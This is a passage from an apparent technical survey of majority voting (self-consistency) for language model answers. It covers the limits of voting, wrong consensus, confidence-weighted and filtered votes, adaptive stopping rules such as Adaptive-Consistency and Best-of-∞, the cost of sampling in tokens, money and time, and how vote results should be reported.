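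Arzhantsev and colleagues also tried to correct for the factor that the decoder leaves out, by writing eight answers in parallel and reweighting them at every token. On the 62 LiveCodeBench problems where the decoder produced usable code both with and without this correction, 41 programs were identical and the other 21 used the same logic. Leaving the factor out therefore seems to make little difference on this kind of task, at least for Qwen3-8B with K = 4. With Qwen3-4B on HumanEval+, marginal sharpening took about three minutes per problem, compared with 115 minutes for power sampling. Marginal sharpening needs the model's token probabilities and control over each token of the answer, so it is mainly for open models.

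## When the answer with most support is wrong

Computing the sum over explanations exactly removes the estimation error of a vote but not the model error, so it would not help on a question whose marginal mode is wrong. For the small model, the exact sum would give B every time, even if C were correct.

### The limit of infinitely many votes

With enough samples, a vote returns the marginal mode, so its accuracy on a single question approaches 100% if that answer is correct and 0% if it is wrong. The table gives the percentage of votes that return the correct answer for two questions, with ties broken at random. On the first question, the correct answer has a marginal probability of 0.6 and a wrong answer has 0.4. On the second, the correct answer has 0.3 and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.2.

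| Samples | First question | Second question | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| 3 | 65 | 28 | 46 |
| 9 | 73 | 22 | 48 |
| 41 | 90 | 7 | 49 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Voting raises the average accuracy from 45% to 50%, but on the second question it replaces an answer that is right 30% of the time with one that is always wrong.

Unlimited voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. When the mode is wrong, the correct answer has less than half of the probability, so voting lowers accuracy by less than 50 points compared with a single sample. When the mode is correct and there are four options, it needs only slightly more than 25% of the probability, so the gain can approach 75 points. A benchmark average can therefore rise even though accuracy falls on most questions. Suppose the correct answer has a marginal probability of 0.2 on six questions,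 where a wrong answer has more, and 0.5 on four others, where it is the mode. Single samples average 32% accuracy and unlimited voting averages 40%, but voting lowers accuracy from 20% to zero on six of the ten questions.

A trial with a few samples can wrongly suggest that voting improves accuracy. If C is the correct answer in the small model, a vote over five samples is right 37% of the time, compared with 36% for a single sample, because A's chance of winning falls before C's does. With 1,280 samples, the vote is right 5% of the time.

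Average accuracy can also rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), whose work Bahuguna discusses, attributed this pattern to benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions. For example, suppose each question has two possible answers, and the correct one has a marginal of 0.7 on one question and 0.45 on another. Average accuracy is 57.5% with one sample and 64% with nine, because accuracy rises faster on the easy question than it falls on the hard one. With unlimited samples, the average drops to 50%.

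### What two samples per question reveal

The limit for a whole benchmark depends on the share of questions for which the marginal mode is correct. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) worked out how much two samples per question can reveal about this share when the correct answers are known. The analysis covers questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. For these, the limit is the share of questions that the model answers correctly more than half the time, plus half the share of exact ties.

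One sample per question shows only a model's average accuracy. Voting doesn't help a model that is always right on 70% of questions and always wrong on the rest, but with enough samples it raises a model that is right 70% of the time on every question to 100%. Two samples per question distinguish these cases, because the first model's answers always match, while the second's differ on 42% of questions.

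Most real cases lie between these extremes, and there two samples per question can reveal little about the accuracy of unlimited votes. For example, a benchmark might have a success probability of 0.6 on half its questions and 0.3 on the other half, again with two possible answers each. A single sample is right 45% of the time, and both samples are right 22.5% of the time. From these two numbers, Liu's formulas put the accuracy of three votes between 40.9% and 45%, but the accuracy of unlimited votes anywhere from 0% to 90%. The true values are 43.2% for three votes and 50% for unlimited votes.

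The range is so wide because a very different benchmark could produce almost the same two numbers. The model might get 10% of the questions wrong every time and the others right about half the time. Unlimited voting would then score 90% if "about half" means slightly more than half, but almost 0% if it means slightly less.

Two samples are more useful for deciding whether to take a few more. Taking a majority vote of three samples instead of using one cannot change accuracy by more than half the rate at which two samples disagree. Liu tested this on yes-or-no judgements about pairs of questions or sentences. For Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 0.2, two samples disagreed on about 0.6% of examples in one task, and the analysis ruled out a gain of more than 0.46 points from three votes. For two other models at a temperature of 2, it guaranteed gains of at least 0.70 and 0.72 points. Liu then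 took a third sample on some of the examples and measured gains of 3.2 and 4.7 points.

### Losses on hard science questions

Bahuguna (August 2026) found small average gains on GPQA Diamond, but going from one sample to a vote over 64 lowered accuracy on 56.6% of its 198 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, an effect Bahuguna calls backfire. The largest losses on a single question were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70, which fits the limits described above.

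Bahuguna had predicted that at least a third of the 151 questions reserved for testing would backfire. The actual rates were 60.3% and 65.6%.

Any loss counts as backfire, so a question on which the correct answer falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one on which it falls from 47%. High backfire rates therefore don't show that voting did great damage on most questions. Nearly every question with a wrong mode counts, and the only exceptions are those the model never answers correctly. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of questions, so its backfire rate of 57% mostly reflects how hard the benchmark was for this model.

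Someone who has to use one method for every question should still vote, since voting has the higher average score. Doing better requires knowing which questions to vote on. If an oracle chose the best number of votes for each question, Qwen would score 48.6% and Llama 44.0%. These figures are too optimistic, because the same samples determine both the choice and the score. Bahuguna estimates that the attainable gain over one sample is more likely 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

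Bahuguna tried two rules that do not use the correct answers. The first draws eight samples and returns their most frequent answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, almost exactly the same as always voting over 64 samples, but used only 63% and 71% as many samples. None of the 22 versions of this rule did meaningfully better.

If six of eight samples agree on an answer, a vote over 64 samples will usually return the same answer. Stopping after eight therefore usually gives the same result as the full vote, whether that result is right or wrong.

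The second rule used how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, and skipped the large vote if the average over four outputs was low. This did not help either. Only one of the roughly 602 tokens in a typical output was the answer, so the average mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

A vote can succeed even when most samples are wrong, if the wrong samples disagree with each other. Althoubi (September 2026) measured how often wrong samples give the same answer when the same Qwen3 weights are used with reasoning on and off, so differences in training cannot explain the results. The study drew eight samples per question and also included four other models.

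The measure is the probability that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer. Suppose five samples for the bus question are wrong, three with the answer 21 and two with 15. Of the ten pairs, three agree on 21 and one agrees on 15, so the measure is 0.4. The table shows the average measure over questions with at least two wrong samples. It also shows the share of questions at risk, meaning those on which fewer than half of the usable samples were correct. All figures are percentages, first with reasoning off and then with reasoning on.

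| Benchmark | Wrong answers coincide, 8B | Wrong answers coincide, 32B | At risk, 8B | At risk, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 37.9 → 50.9 | 29.7 → 48.7 | 11.4 → 3.4 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| AIME | 14.1 → 26.3 | 9.6 → 19.3 | 79.8 → 17.0 | 78.7 → 13.9 |
| AMC | 21.8 → 25.3 | 16.3 → 59.4 | 30.5 → 6.0 | 31.4 → 4.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.0 → 77.1 | 60.9 → 74.4 | 47.0 → 33.9 | 38.8 → 27.3 |
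| MMLU-Pro | 60.1 → 74.8 | 59.0 → 77.1 | 21.4 → 15.0 | 18.6 → 11.4 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on. Some comparisons use few questions, and only six of the ten differences are clearly above zero individually. Fewer questions get wrong answers with reasoning on, and those questions are harder, which could distort the averages. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions with at least two wrong samples in each mode. One comparison had too few such questions, but in the other nine, wrong answers again matched more often with reasoning on.

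Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions at risk from 36.9% to 13.6%. The vote therefore depends on wrong answers disagreeing for fewer questions, but they are less likely to disagree on those questions. These effects roughly cancel. As reported earlier, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

The evidence on how much concentrated errors reduce the vote's accuracy is weaker. When one to three of eight samples were correct, the vote returned the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, partly because there were so few questions on which most of the reasoning models' samples were wrong.

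### How much wrong consensus the marginals explain

Wrong answers could coincide because the model has a fixed preference for one wrong answer to a question, or because something else links the samples in a run. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to measure how much of the agreement a fixed preference explains.

They used questions with several runs, each with its own vote. They set aside one run in which the vote was wrong and used the others to estimate how often the model was right and which wrong answers it favoured. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities, kept the simulated runs in which a wrong answer won, and compared the winner's average share of the votes with its share in the real runs. If wrong winners had 60% of the votes in the real runs and 45% in the simulated ones, the fixed preference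 would explain 75% of the agreement.

| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 family | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Qwen and Gemma models with open weights | 100–101% | 101–106% |

Values above 100% come from estimating the preferences with few runs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to data they simulated from fixed preferences, they found almost the same excess.

The result for the open models is what probability theory predicts. Samples drawn independently from one model with the same prompt and settings share a marginal distribution over answers, and nothing else links them. If the most probable answer under that distribution is wrong, that is enough to explain a wrong consensus, though not why the model gives that answer the highest probability.

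The figures for GPT-4.1 may be lower because of how the data were collected. Kaihua Ding gathered the runs from 53 people, each with their own prompt. A different prompt is a different x and can have different marginals, so a simulation with one fixed preference per question would be expected to miss some of the agreement. For the open models, Zhang and colleagues used one prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and four runs of 32 votes per question. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of how the samples were collected. When Zhang and colleagues let the preferences vary between runs, the simulation produced more agreement than the GPT-4.1 runs on AIME had, so differences between prompts could account for the whole gap.

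### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Agreement is still evidence that an answer is right, though wrong consensus weakens it. Althoubi used the AUROC to measure how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500, it was 0.95 with reasoning off and 0.92 with reasoning on. On the other four benchmarks combined, it was 0.87 with reasoning off and 0.81 with reasoning on.

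Agreement among samples is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the model is close to guessing. The table shows how often the most frequent answer was correct in Bahuguna's experiment, by its share of the samples.

| Share of the samples | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25–50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50–75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75–100% | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Llama-3-8B, answers given by at least three quarters of the samples were correct no more often than answers with much less support. Only 35 questions had such strong agreement, so the small decline in accuracy may be chance. Bahuguna does not explain why accuracy failed to rise with agreement. Althoubi proposes that concentrated errors are the cause, but Llama-3-8B is not a reasoning model, so the effect of switching reasoning on cannot explain its results.

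Lucky guesses also limit how well agreement can predict correctness on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA Diamond, agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B. Althoubi calculates that if the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 53% of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and no signal from its outputs could exceed an AUROC of 0.735. Samples can also agree because the model favours options in certain positions. According to Althoubi, Ding found that shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.

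The most common answer may change with the prompt even when nearly all samples agree on it. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of runs by GPT-4.1-mini on the same GPQA questions. When at least 98% of the samples in one run agreed, the other run had a different most common answer 17% of the time. Another 50 samples from the same distribution would almost never reverse so large a majority, so these reversals point to differences between the runs.

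Stronger models make fewer errors, but many of the remaining ones are consistent. Bahuguna summarises a 2026 study by another Zhang and colleagues that tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with reworded versions of each financial question. The models answered about nine in ten correctly, but 60% of their errors occurred when at least 80% of the answers agreed. The two models also shared such errors 3.5 times as often as expected if their errors were independent.

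### Giving confident outputs more weight

Exact marginalisation cannot overturn a wrong mode, but weighted voting can. If an output with explanation e and answer a has weight w(e, a), then with enough samples the answers' totals are proportional to

m(a | x) × (average weight of the outputs that end in a)

For the second question above, the correct answer has probability 0.3 and its rival 0.5, so the correct answer wins the weighted vote if its outputs have, on average, more than 5/3 times the weight of the rival's. Weights that favour wrong outputs can also make a wrong answer win when the most probable answer is correct. The weights therefore need to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

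Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, took the weights from the model's judgement of its own work. In the best version of their method, CISC, the program adds a short prompt after each output that asks the model to rate its confidence as 0 or 1. The probability of "1" is the confidence c. The weight of output i among the sampled outputs j is then

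wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

T here is a separate setting from the sampling temperature. Suppose three outputs give 21 with a confidence of 0.80 each, and two give 20 with 0.95 each. At T = 1, the majority answer, 21, still wins with 56% of the weight. At T = 0.25, 20 wins with 55%. When T is very small, the most confident output determines the answer, and when T is very large, the result is a plain vote.

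CISC improved on plain voting in nearly all combinations of nine models and four benchmarks. With ten samples, it matched the accuracy of a plain vote over an average of 18.6 samples. When both methods used the same number of samples, CISC was slightly more accurate, with a relative gain of 1.6% at five samples and 1.1% at ten. A model that scored 70% would therefore gain about one point. Such a small gain can save many samples because the accuracy of a plain vote rises slowly as samples are added in this range.

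The best-calibrated form of confidence was the least useful. Asking the model to write 0 or 1 and using that digit as the score gave the lowest calibration error, but saved only 10% of the samples at a budget of ten, compared with 46% for the probability of "1". A score can be perfectly calibrated if it is 0.95 for every answer to easy questions and 0.05 for every answer to hard ones, but it is then useless for choosing between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong outputs for the same question. The probability of "1" was higher for the right output in 62.3% of pairs, and the written rating was higher in 52.2%.

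### Keeping only the confident outputs

DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), measures confidence from the model's token probabilities. At each position, it averages −log p over the k most probable tokens. This average is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the others then have very small probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, it is 1.97, and for two with probability 0.5 each, it is 0.69. One version of the method averages these values over the last 2,048 tokens of an output, and another over the least confident passages.

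DeepConf can use the resulting scores to weight votes, and can also discard all but the highest-scoring outputs before voting. The table compares the percentage of correct answers from these uses on two mathematics competitions, with 512 samples per question. "Weights only" uses the average confidence over the whole output, and the last column keeps the 10% of outputs with the highest confidence over their final 2,048 tokens.

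| Model | Competition | Plain vote | Weights only | Top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

In the 14 combinations of model and benchmark that Fu and colleagues tested, weighting alone changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Keeping the top 10% raised accuracy in 11 combinations and lowered it in three. These competitions have about 30 questions each, so the largest gain, 14.3 points, corresponds to about four questions.

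Discarding outputs gives them a weight of zero, which can produce the large ratio that mild weights cannot. On the question where the correct answer has a marginal of 0.3 and its rival 0.5, keeping 15% of the correct outputs and 8% of the rival's would leave 0.045 against 0.040, so the correct answer would win.

### Why the results differ

Althoubi found no such benefit from weighting. The study compared seven weighting methods with plain voting on eight model settings and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 comparisons. Six methods each used one confidence signal as a vote weight, and the seventh combined the signals. No comparison showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance.

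These results do not rule out a gain of the size that CISC achieved. With only eight samples, weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time and differed in 1,010 decisions, or fewer than four per comparison. To pass the corrected threshold, a method would need at least 13 differences on one benchmark, all in its favour, so a typical comparison had too few differences to pass. When the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time. The average gain was 0.6 points on the 90 AIME questions and 0.15 points on the 500 in MATH-500. Taubenfeld and colleagues used thousands of questions on most of their benchmarks, which makes small gains easier to detect.

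The effect of reweighting also depends on the model. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models from 2024, while half of Althoubi's settings used reasoning models that were already right about 95% of the time on MATH-500. If nearly all samples agree on the correct answer, reweighting them has no effect. How the weights are scaled matters too. Without the exponential formula and its tuned T, CISC's saving with ten samples fell from 46% to 32%.

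A signal that works for one model may fail for another. When Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals to Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer token counted in favour of an output when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Bahuguna found that high-probability answer tokens were somewhat more common among correct samples across all questions, but detected no difference between right and wrong samples for the same question. In CISC, the model judges a finished output, which may reveal errors that the answer token's probability does not.

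Althoubi's test excluded methods that discard outputs, so it did not cover the versions of DeepConf with the largest gains. With eight samples, keeping the top 10% would leave only one. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tried DeepConf's scores with 128 samples, where the top 10% is about 13, compared with 51 of the 512 in the original experiment. Most versions gave nearly the same results as plain voting, and keeping only the top 10% worked less well than it had with 512 samples. The paper attributes the weaker result to having fewer samples, but did not repeat its test with 512.

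## How many samples to draw and what they cost

DeepConf's largest gains took 512 outputs per question, while greedy decoding takes one. Most providers charge by the token, so the price of answering a question by vote depends mainly on the number and length of the outputs.

### Tokens, money and delay

To calculate a bill, OpenAI multiplies the input, cached input and output tokens by their respective rates and adds the results. For a vote over n outputs, this gives

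cost = n × (tokens per output) × (output price) + (charges for the prompt)

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model of that name, the company's most capable generally available one for technical work, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An output with a 10,000-token explanation therefore costs $0.40, and a vote over 64 such outputs costs $25.60.

The prompt usually adds little to the cost. Sending a 2,000-token prompt 64 times costs $1.02. With a 100,000-token document in the prompt, the cost rises to $51.20, twice the price of the explanations. Caching stores the processed prompt for later requests to reuse. Anthropic's *Pricing* sets the price of storing a prompt for five minutes at 1.25 times the input price, and reading a stored prompt costs $0.20 per million tokens on Fable 5.2. At those rates, the document would cost about $2.26 for all 64 requests.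 The first request has to store the prompt before the other 63 can reuse it.

Anthropic also halves its token prices for batch jobs that do not need an immediate reply. If that discount covers Fable 5.2, as it covered the previous version, the 64 explanations cost $12.80.

A vote adds little delay if the samples run in parallel. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 47 tokens per second for that OpenAI model, after an initial wait of 3.4 seconds. At that speed, a 10,000-token output takes about 3.6 minutes, and generating 64 of them one after another takes nearly four hours. In parallel, they take as long as the slowest one. If that output runs to 30,000 tokens, the vote takes almost 11 minutes, though it can stop earlier if the unfinished outputs can no longer change the result.

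### Easy questions and near-ties

Suppose the correct answer to an easy question has a marginal probability of 0.95 and a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.05. One sample is right 95% of the time, and a vote over three is right 99.3% of the time. Increasing the vote from three samples to 64 costs another $24.40 and can add at most 0.7 points.

For the small model, by contrast, B leads C by only 0.04. Reducing C's chance of being ahead in the vote to 5% takes about 1,280 samples, which would cost $512 at the same price per output. If each answer's marginal is its chance of being correct, B is right 40% of the time and C 36%, so returning B instead of C gains only four percentage points. Near-ties cost the most to settle, and settling them improves accuracy the least, as long as the marginals are a fair guide to the truth. It therefore makes sense to stop early on easy questions and cap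 the number of samples on the others.

### Stopping when the lead is clear

Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed a method called Adaptive-Consistency that does both:

1. Sample one output and add its answer to the count.
2. Take the votes for the leading answer, v₁, and for the runner-up, v₂.
3. Compute the probability that the leader has the larger marginal of the two, assuming that every split between them was equally likely before the first vote.
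4. Stop if this probability exceeds 0.95 or if there are 40 outputs. Otherwise, sample again.

Under that assumption, the leader's share of the two marginals has a Beta distribution with parameters v₁ + 1 and v₂ + 1. The probability in step 3 equals the chance of getting at most v₁ heads in v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. If the first four answers agree, this probability is 31/32 ≈ 0.97 and sampling stops. If the vote is three to two, it is 42/64 ≈ 0.66 and sampling continues. The leader needs six votes to stop sampling if the runner-up has one, and eight if the runner-up has two.

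On 17 datasets and three models, the adaptive method needed 3.3 times fewer samples on average than voting over a fixed number of samples, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo needed an average of 10.0 samples instead of 40, and the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 21.7. At the same average number of samples, the adaptive method was up to five points more accurate than the fixed vote.

The 0.95 is not guaranteed for any particular question. If the small model's first four outputs agree, the rule gives their answer a 97% chance of being the model's most probable answer, but that answer is B only 56% of the time. The rule assumes that near-ties between the top answers are no more likely than large gaps, and on this question the top answers are nearly tied.

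Deciding after each output whether to stop is also slower than sampling in parallel. Ten outputs from GPT-6 Astra would take 36 minutes one after another. Drawing them in batches of four or eight recovers some of the speed but wastes a few samples.

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, replaced the two-answer comparison with a model of the whole set of answers. Suppose a program has seen s different answers, with N₁, N₂, …, Nₛ votes. A Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two options, describes which marginals are plausible given these votes. Its parameters in the experiments are Nᵢ + 1 for each answer seen and α = 0.3 for all answers not yet seen. The program then does the following after each new output:

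1. It draws 1,000 sets of marginals from the Dirichlet distribution.
2. It finds P, the fraction of sets in which the current leader has the largest marginal.
3. It computes the Bayes factor, s × P / (1 − P), which measures how strongly the votes support the leader. The factor s allows for the lower initial chance of any one answer when there are more candidates.
4. It stops if the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of outputs reaches a cap.

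The table gives exact values in place of the 1,000 random draws.

| Votes so far | P | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–0 | 0.934 | 14 |
| 2–0 | 0.974 | 37 |
| 3–0 | 0.989 | 89 |
| 4–0 | 0.995 | 204 |
| 3–2 | 0.653 | 3.8 |

With a threshold of 100, four agreeing answers are enough to end the vote, just as in Adaptive-Consistency. The experiments used thresholds from 2 to over 300. By this formula, any threshold of 10 or less would end the vote after a single output.

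Komiyama and colleagues prove that the method returns the marginal mode with certainty in the limit as the threshold and the cap grow. They also show that, with high probability, the number of samples it needs grows no faster than 1/δ², up to a logarithmic factor, where δ is the gap between the two largest marginals. In their tests, the method was never worse than the Beta rule and sometimes better.

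A program needs a different kind of rule to bound the chance of stopping at the wrong answer. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes two such rules: CITE, which an earlier section covered, and MMC, which certifies that an answer has more than half of the probability. MMC could never certify B in the small model, because B's marginal is only 0.40. The same paper cites results on choosing an answer with a verifier, which is a program or model that scores each output. Halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed for a vote, but only doubles the number needed with a verifier.

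### The estimated limit of voting

Komiyama and colleagues tested 11 open models with up to 32 billion weights on up to four benchmarks. They collected at least 80 outputs per question for each model-benchmark pair and drew all votes from these stored outputs. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, the adaptive method used an average of three samples to match the accuracy of a fixed vote over ten, and about ten to match a fixed vote over 100. The saving in tokens was smaller because the method mostly skips samples on easy questions, which tend to have shorter outputs.

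The stored outputs also give an estimate of accuracy with unlimited votes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from one sample, then from unlimited votes, for the six models tested on all four benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 71.5 → 86.7 | 62.7 → 76.7 | 66.1 → 69.2 | 94.5 → 96.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0 → 90.0 | 74.4 → 90.0 | 64.2 → 72.2 | 92.8 → 96.0 |
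| MetaStone-S1-32B | 82.0 → 86.7 | 74.7 → 80.0 | 67.0 → 70.7 | 94.7 → 95.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 71.6 → 86.7 | 60.0 → 73.3 | 58.4 → 62.6 | 93.8 → 95.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.9 → 86.7 | 64.3 → 83.3 | 65.8 → 72.7 | 87.8 → 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 90.5 → 93.3 | 85.8 → 90.0 | 72.0 → 73.2 | 95.4 → 96.0 |

The gains were largest on AIME, where answers are whole numbers up to 999 and wrong answers can be spread over many values. GPT-OSS-20B solved problem 13 of AIME 2025 in 17 of 85 outputs, yet the correct answer was the most frequent. Phi-4-reasoning solved problem 22 in a larger share of its outputs, 45 of 160, but one wrong answer appeared more often than the correct one.

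These limits are estimates. In the small model, C would be ahead of B after 80 samples about 34% of the time, so a question that close could easily be miscounted. On AIME, each miscounted question changes the estimate by 3.3 points.

The first few votes bring most of the gain. With five votes, GPT-OSS-20B scored 88.1% on AIME 2024, 85.4% on AIME 2025, 70.1% on GPQA Diamond and 95.3% on MATH500. Depending on the benchmark, its gain over one sample was between 71% and 84% of the gain at the estimated limit.

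### A stronger model or a longer explanation

In the same data, one output from a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, did slightly better than a vote over five outputs from GPT-OSS-20B on every benchmark, by between 0.1 and 2.4 points. Averaged over all the stored outputs, GPT-OSS-20B wrote about 3,600 tokens per output and the Qwen model about 7,200, so the five outputs took roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as the one. They would still be cheaper if each GPT-OSS-20B token cost less than two fifths as much as a Qwen token.

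Price gaps of that size exist between models from the same developer. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a quarter of the price of Fable 5.2. At OpenAI's September 2026 prices, GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much as GPT-6 Sol. Whether a vote over four or five outputs from the cheaper model matches one output from the more expensive model depends on the task.

Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that small models did better with little computation, and larger ones overtook them once the small models' accuracy levelled off. On MATH500, the mathematics model Llemma-7B stayed ahead of its 34-billion-parameter version until the smaller model had drawn 128 samples. Their main experiments used a separate reward model to score the outputs, so the crossover may come at a different point with a plain vote.

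A program can also mix models by picking one at random for each output. The vote then estimates a weighted average of the models' answer marginals. GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-reasoning together reached an estimated limit of 93.3% on AIME 2025, one question more than GPT-OSS-20B alone. Choosing good weights requires questions with known answers. When Komiyama and colleagues chose the weights on AIME 2024 and tested them on AIME 2025, the mixture did at least as well as its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations.

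Unlike extra votes, a longer explanation can correct a wrong mode, because it can change the marginals. In Althoubi's MATH-500 experiments, described earlier, models without reasoning did worse with eight votes than reasoning models did with a single output. The experiments set the number of outputs, not the number of tokens, so they don't show which method gains more per dollar.

The length of a single explanation is also limited. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can write at most 128,000 tokens in one output, a fifth of the 640,000 in the 64-sample vote. A 128,000-token explanation would cost $6.40 and take about 45 minutes at the speed Vercel lists. Twelve or thirteen parallel outputs of 10,000 tokens each would cost about the same and finish in under four minutes if none ran long.

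### What developers sell and report

Developers used to publish vote scores for their reasoning models, such as the "consensus" results for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic's November 2026 benchmark table for Fable 5.2 lists effort levels, which control how much work the model puts into a response, but no vote counts. OpenAI offers five effort levels for GPT-6 Astra, from low to max. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, whereas voting improves results by using more tokens.

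OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* reported in August 2025 that subscribers paying Google $250 a month would get a version of Gemini that considers several ideas at once and uses the outputs to choose the best answer. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credits this parallel reasoning for scores of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.1% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 with code execution. Neither account mentions counting matching answers, so it is unclear whether the product uses anything like self-consistency.

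### Measuring and reporting a vote

Someone who wants to know how consistent a model is must divide a fixed number of calls between different questions and repeated samples. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, studied this for yes-or-no questions. The quantity of interest is the probability that a sample disagrees with the model's own most probable answer, averaged over questions. With m questions and n samples of each, the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

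1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

For 10,000 calls, the bound on the typical error is smallest, at about 6.3 percentage points, with about 63 questions and 160 samples of each. Too few samples per question make a model look more consistent than it is, and with only one, the estimated disagreement is always zero. The formula applies to consistency, not accuracy.

A log that marks each output only as right or wrong does not determine the accuracy of a vote. The number of unreadable outputs also matters, because these are excluded from the vote. If one of three outputs is correct and the other two are unreadable, the correct answer wins. Gui and colleagues derived the range of accuracies consistent with such logs and applied their methods to about 1.4 million stored outputs from 24 model configurations. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, knowing the number of unreadable outputs and answer options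 cut the width of the range by more than half. Knowing how many times each answer occurs removes the uncertainty for the stored outputs.

A published vote score should come with the number of samples, the temperature and truncation settings, the rule for matching answers, the tie rule and the treatment of unreadable outputs. A model with 50 correct, 30 wrong and 20 unreadable outputs has a single-sample accuracy of 50% if the unreadable ones count as wrong, but 62.5% if they are excluded. Komiyama and colleagues removed unreadable outputs, which they say benefited some of the weaker models. For an adaptive method, readers also need the stopping threshold, the cap, and the average number of samples and tokens.

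Papers should state which source of chance their error bars cover. Komiyama and colleagues report an accuracy of 85.4% ± 2.0 points for five votes from GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, where ±2.0 is two standard errors over 16 repeated trials. All 16 trials used the same 30 questions. For a new set of 30 questions of similar difficulty, the uncertainty could be as large as ±13 points.

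## What the shortcuts do to the explanation itself

Greedy decoding and voting are both ways of getting an answer, but people often read the explanation that comes with it as the reason for it. In the small model, greedy decoding produces the explanation U, U1 and the answer A. The model writes this explanation only 24% of the time and otherwise reaches a different answer, which a user can't tell from the greedy output alone. A vote with enough samples returns B but no explanation for it, so a program that shows an explanation has to choose one afterwards.

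### Choosing an explanation after a vote

The posterior p(e | x, a) from the discussion of importance sampling is the probability of each explanation given the answer. For the winning answer, B, it is 0.45 for U2, 0.45 for U3 and 0.10 for V2. Explanations that start with U therefore provide nine tenths of B's support, but no single explanation provides as much as half. The posterior does not measure the support for the answer itself. U1 has a posterior probability of 1 given A, although A is the least likely answer.

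Training a model to sample from this posterior is difficult, as described earlier, but a vote already provides such samples. A program can randomly pick one of the outputs that gave the winning answer. If the outputs were sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, this is an exact draw from the posterior, because the vote depends only on the answers. The drawback is that two users may see different arguments for the same answer, and one in ten users would see V2, which the model rarely writes.

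Showing the most probable supporting output avoids V2 but requires breaking the tie between U2 and U3. When outputs are long, this rule favours short explanations and predictable wording. Probability is also a poor guide to whether an explanation is right. In *Cycles of Thought*, Becker and Soatto (2024) had GPT-3.5 write explanations for correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. Explanations for correct answers had slightly higher average log probabilities per token, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

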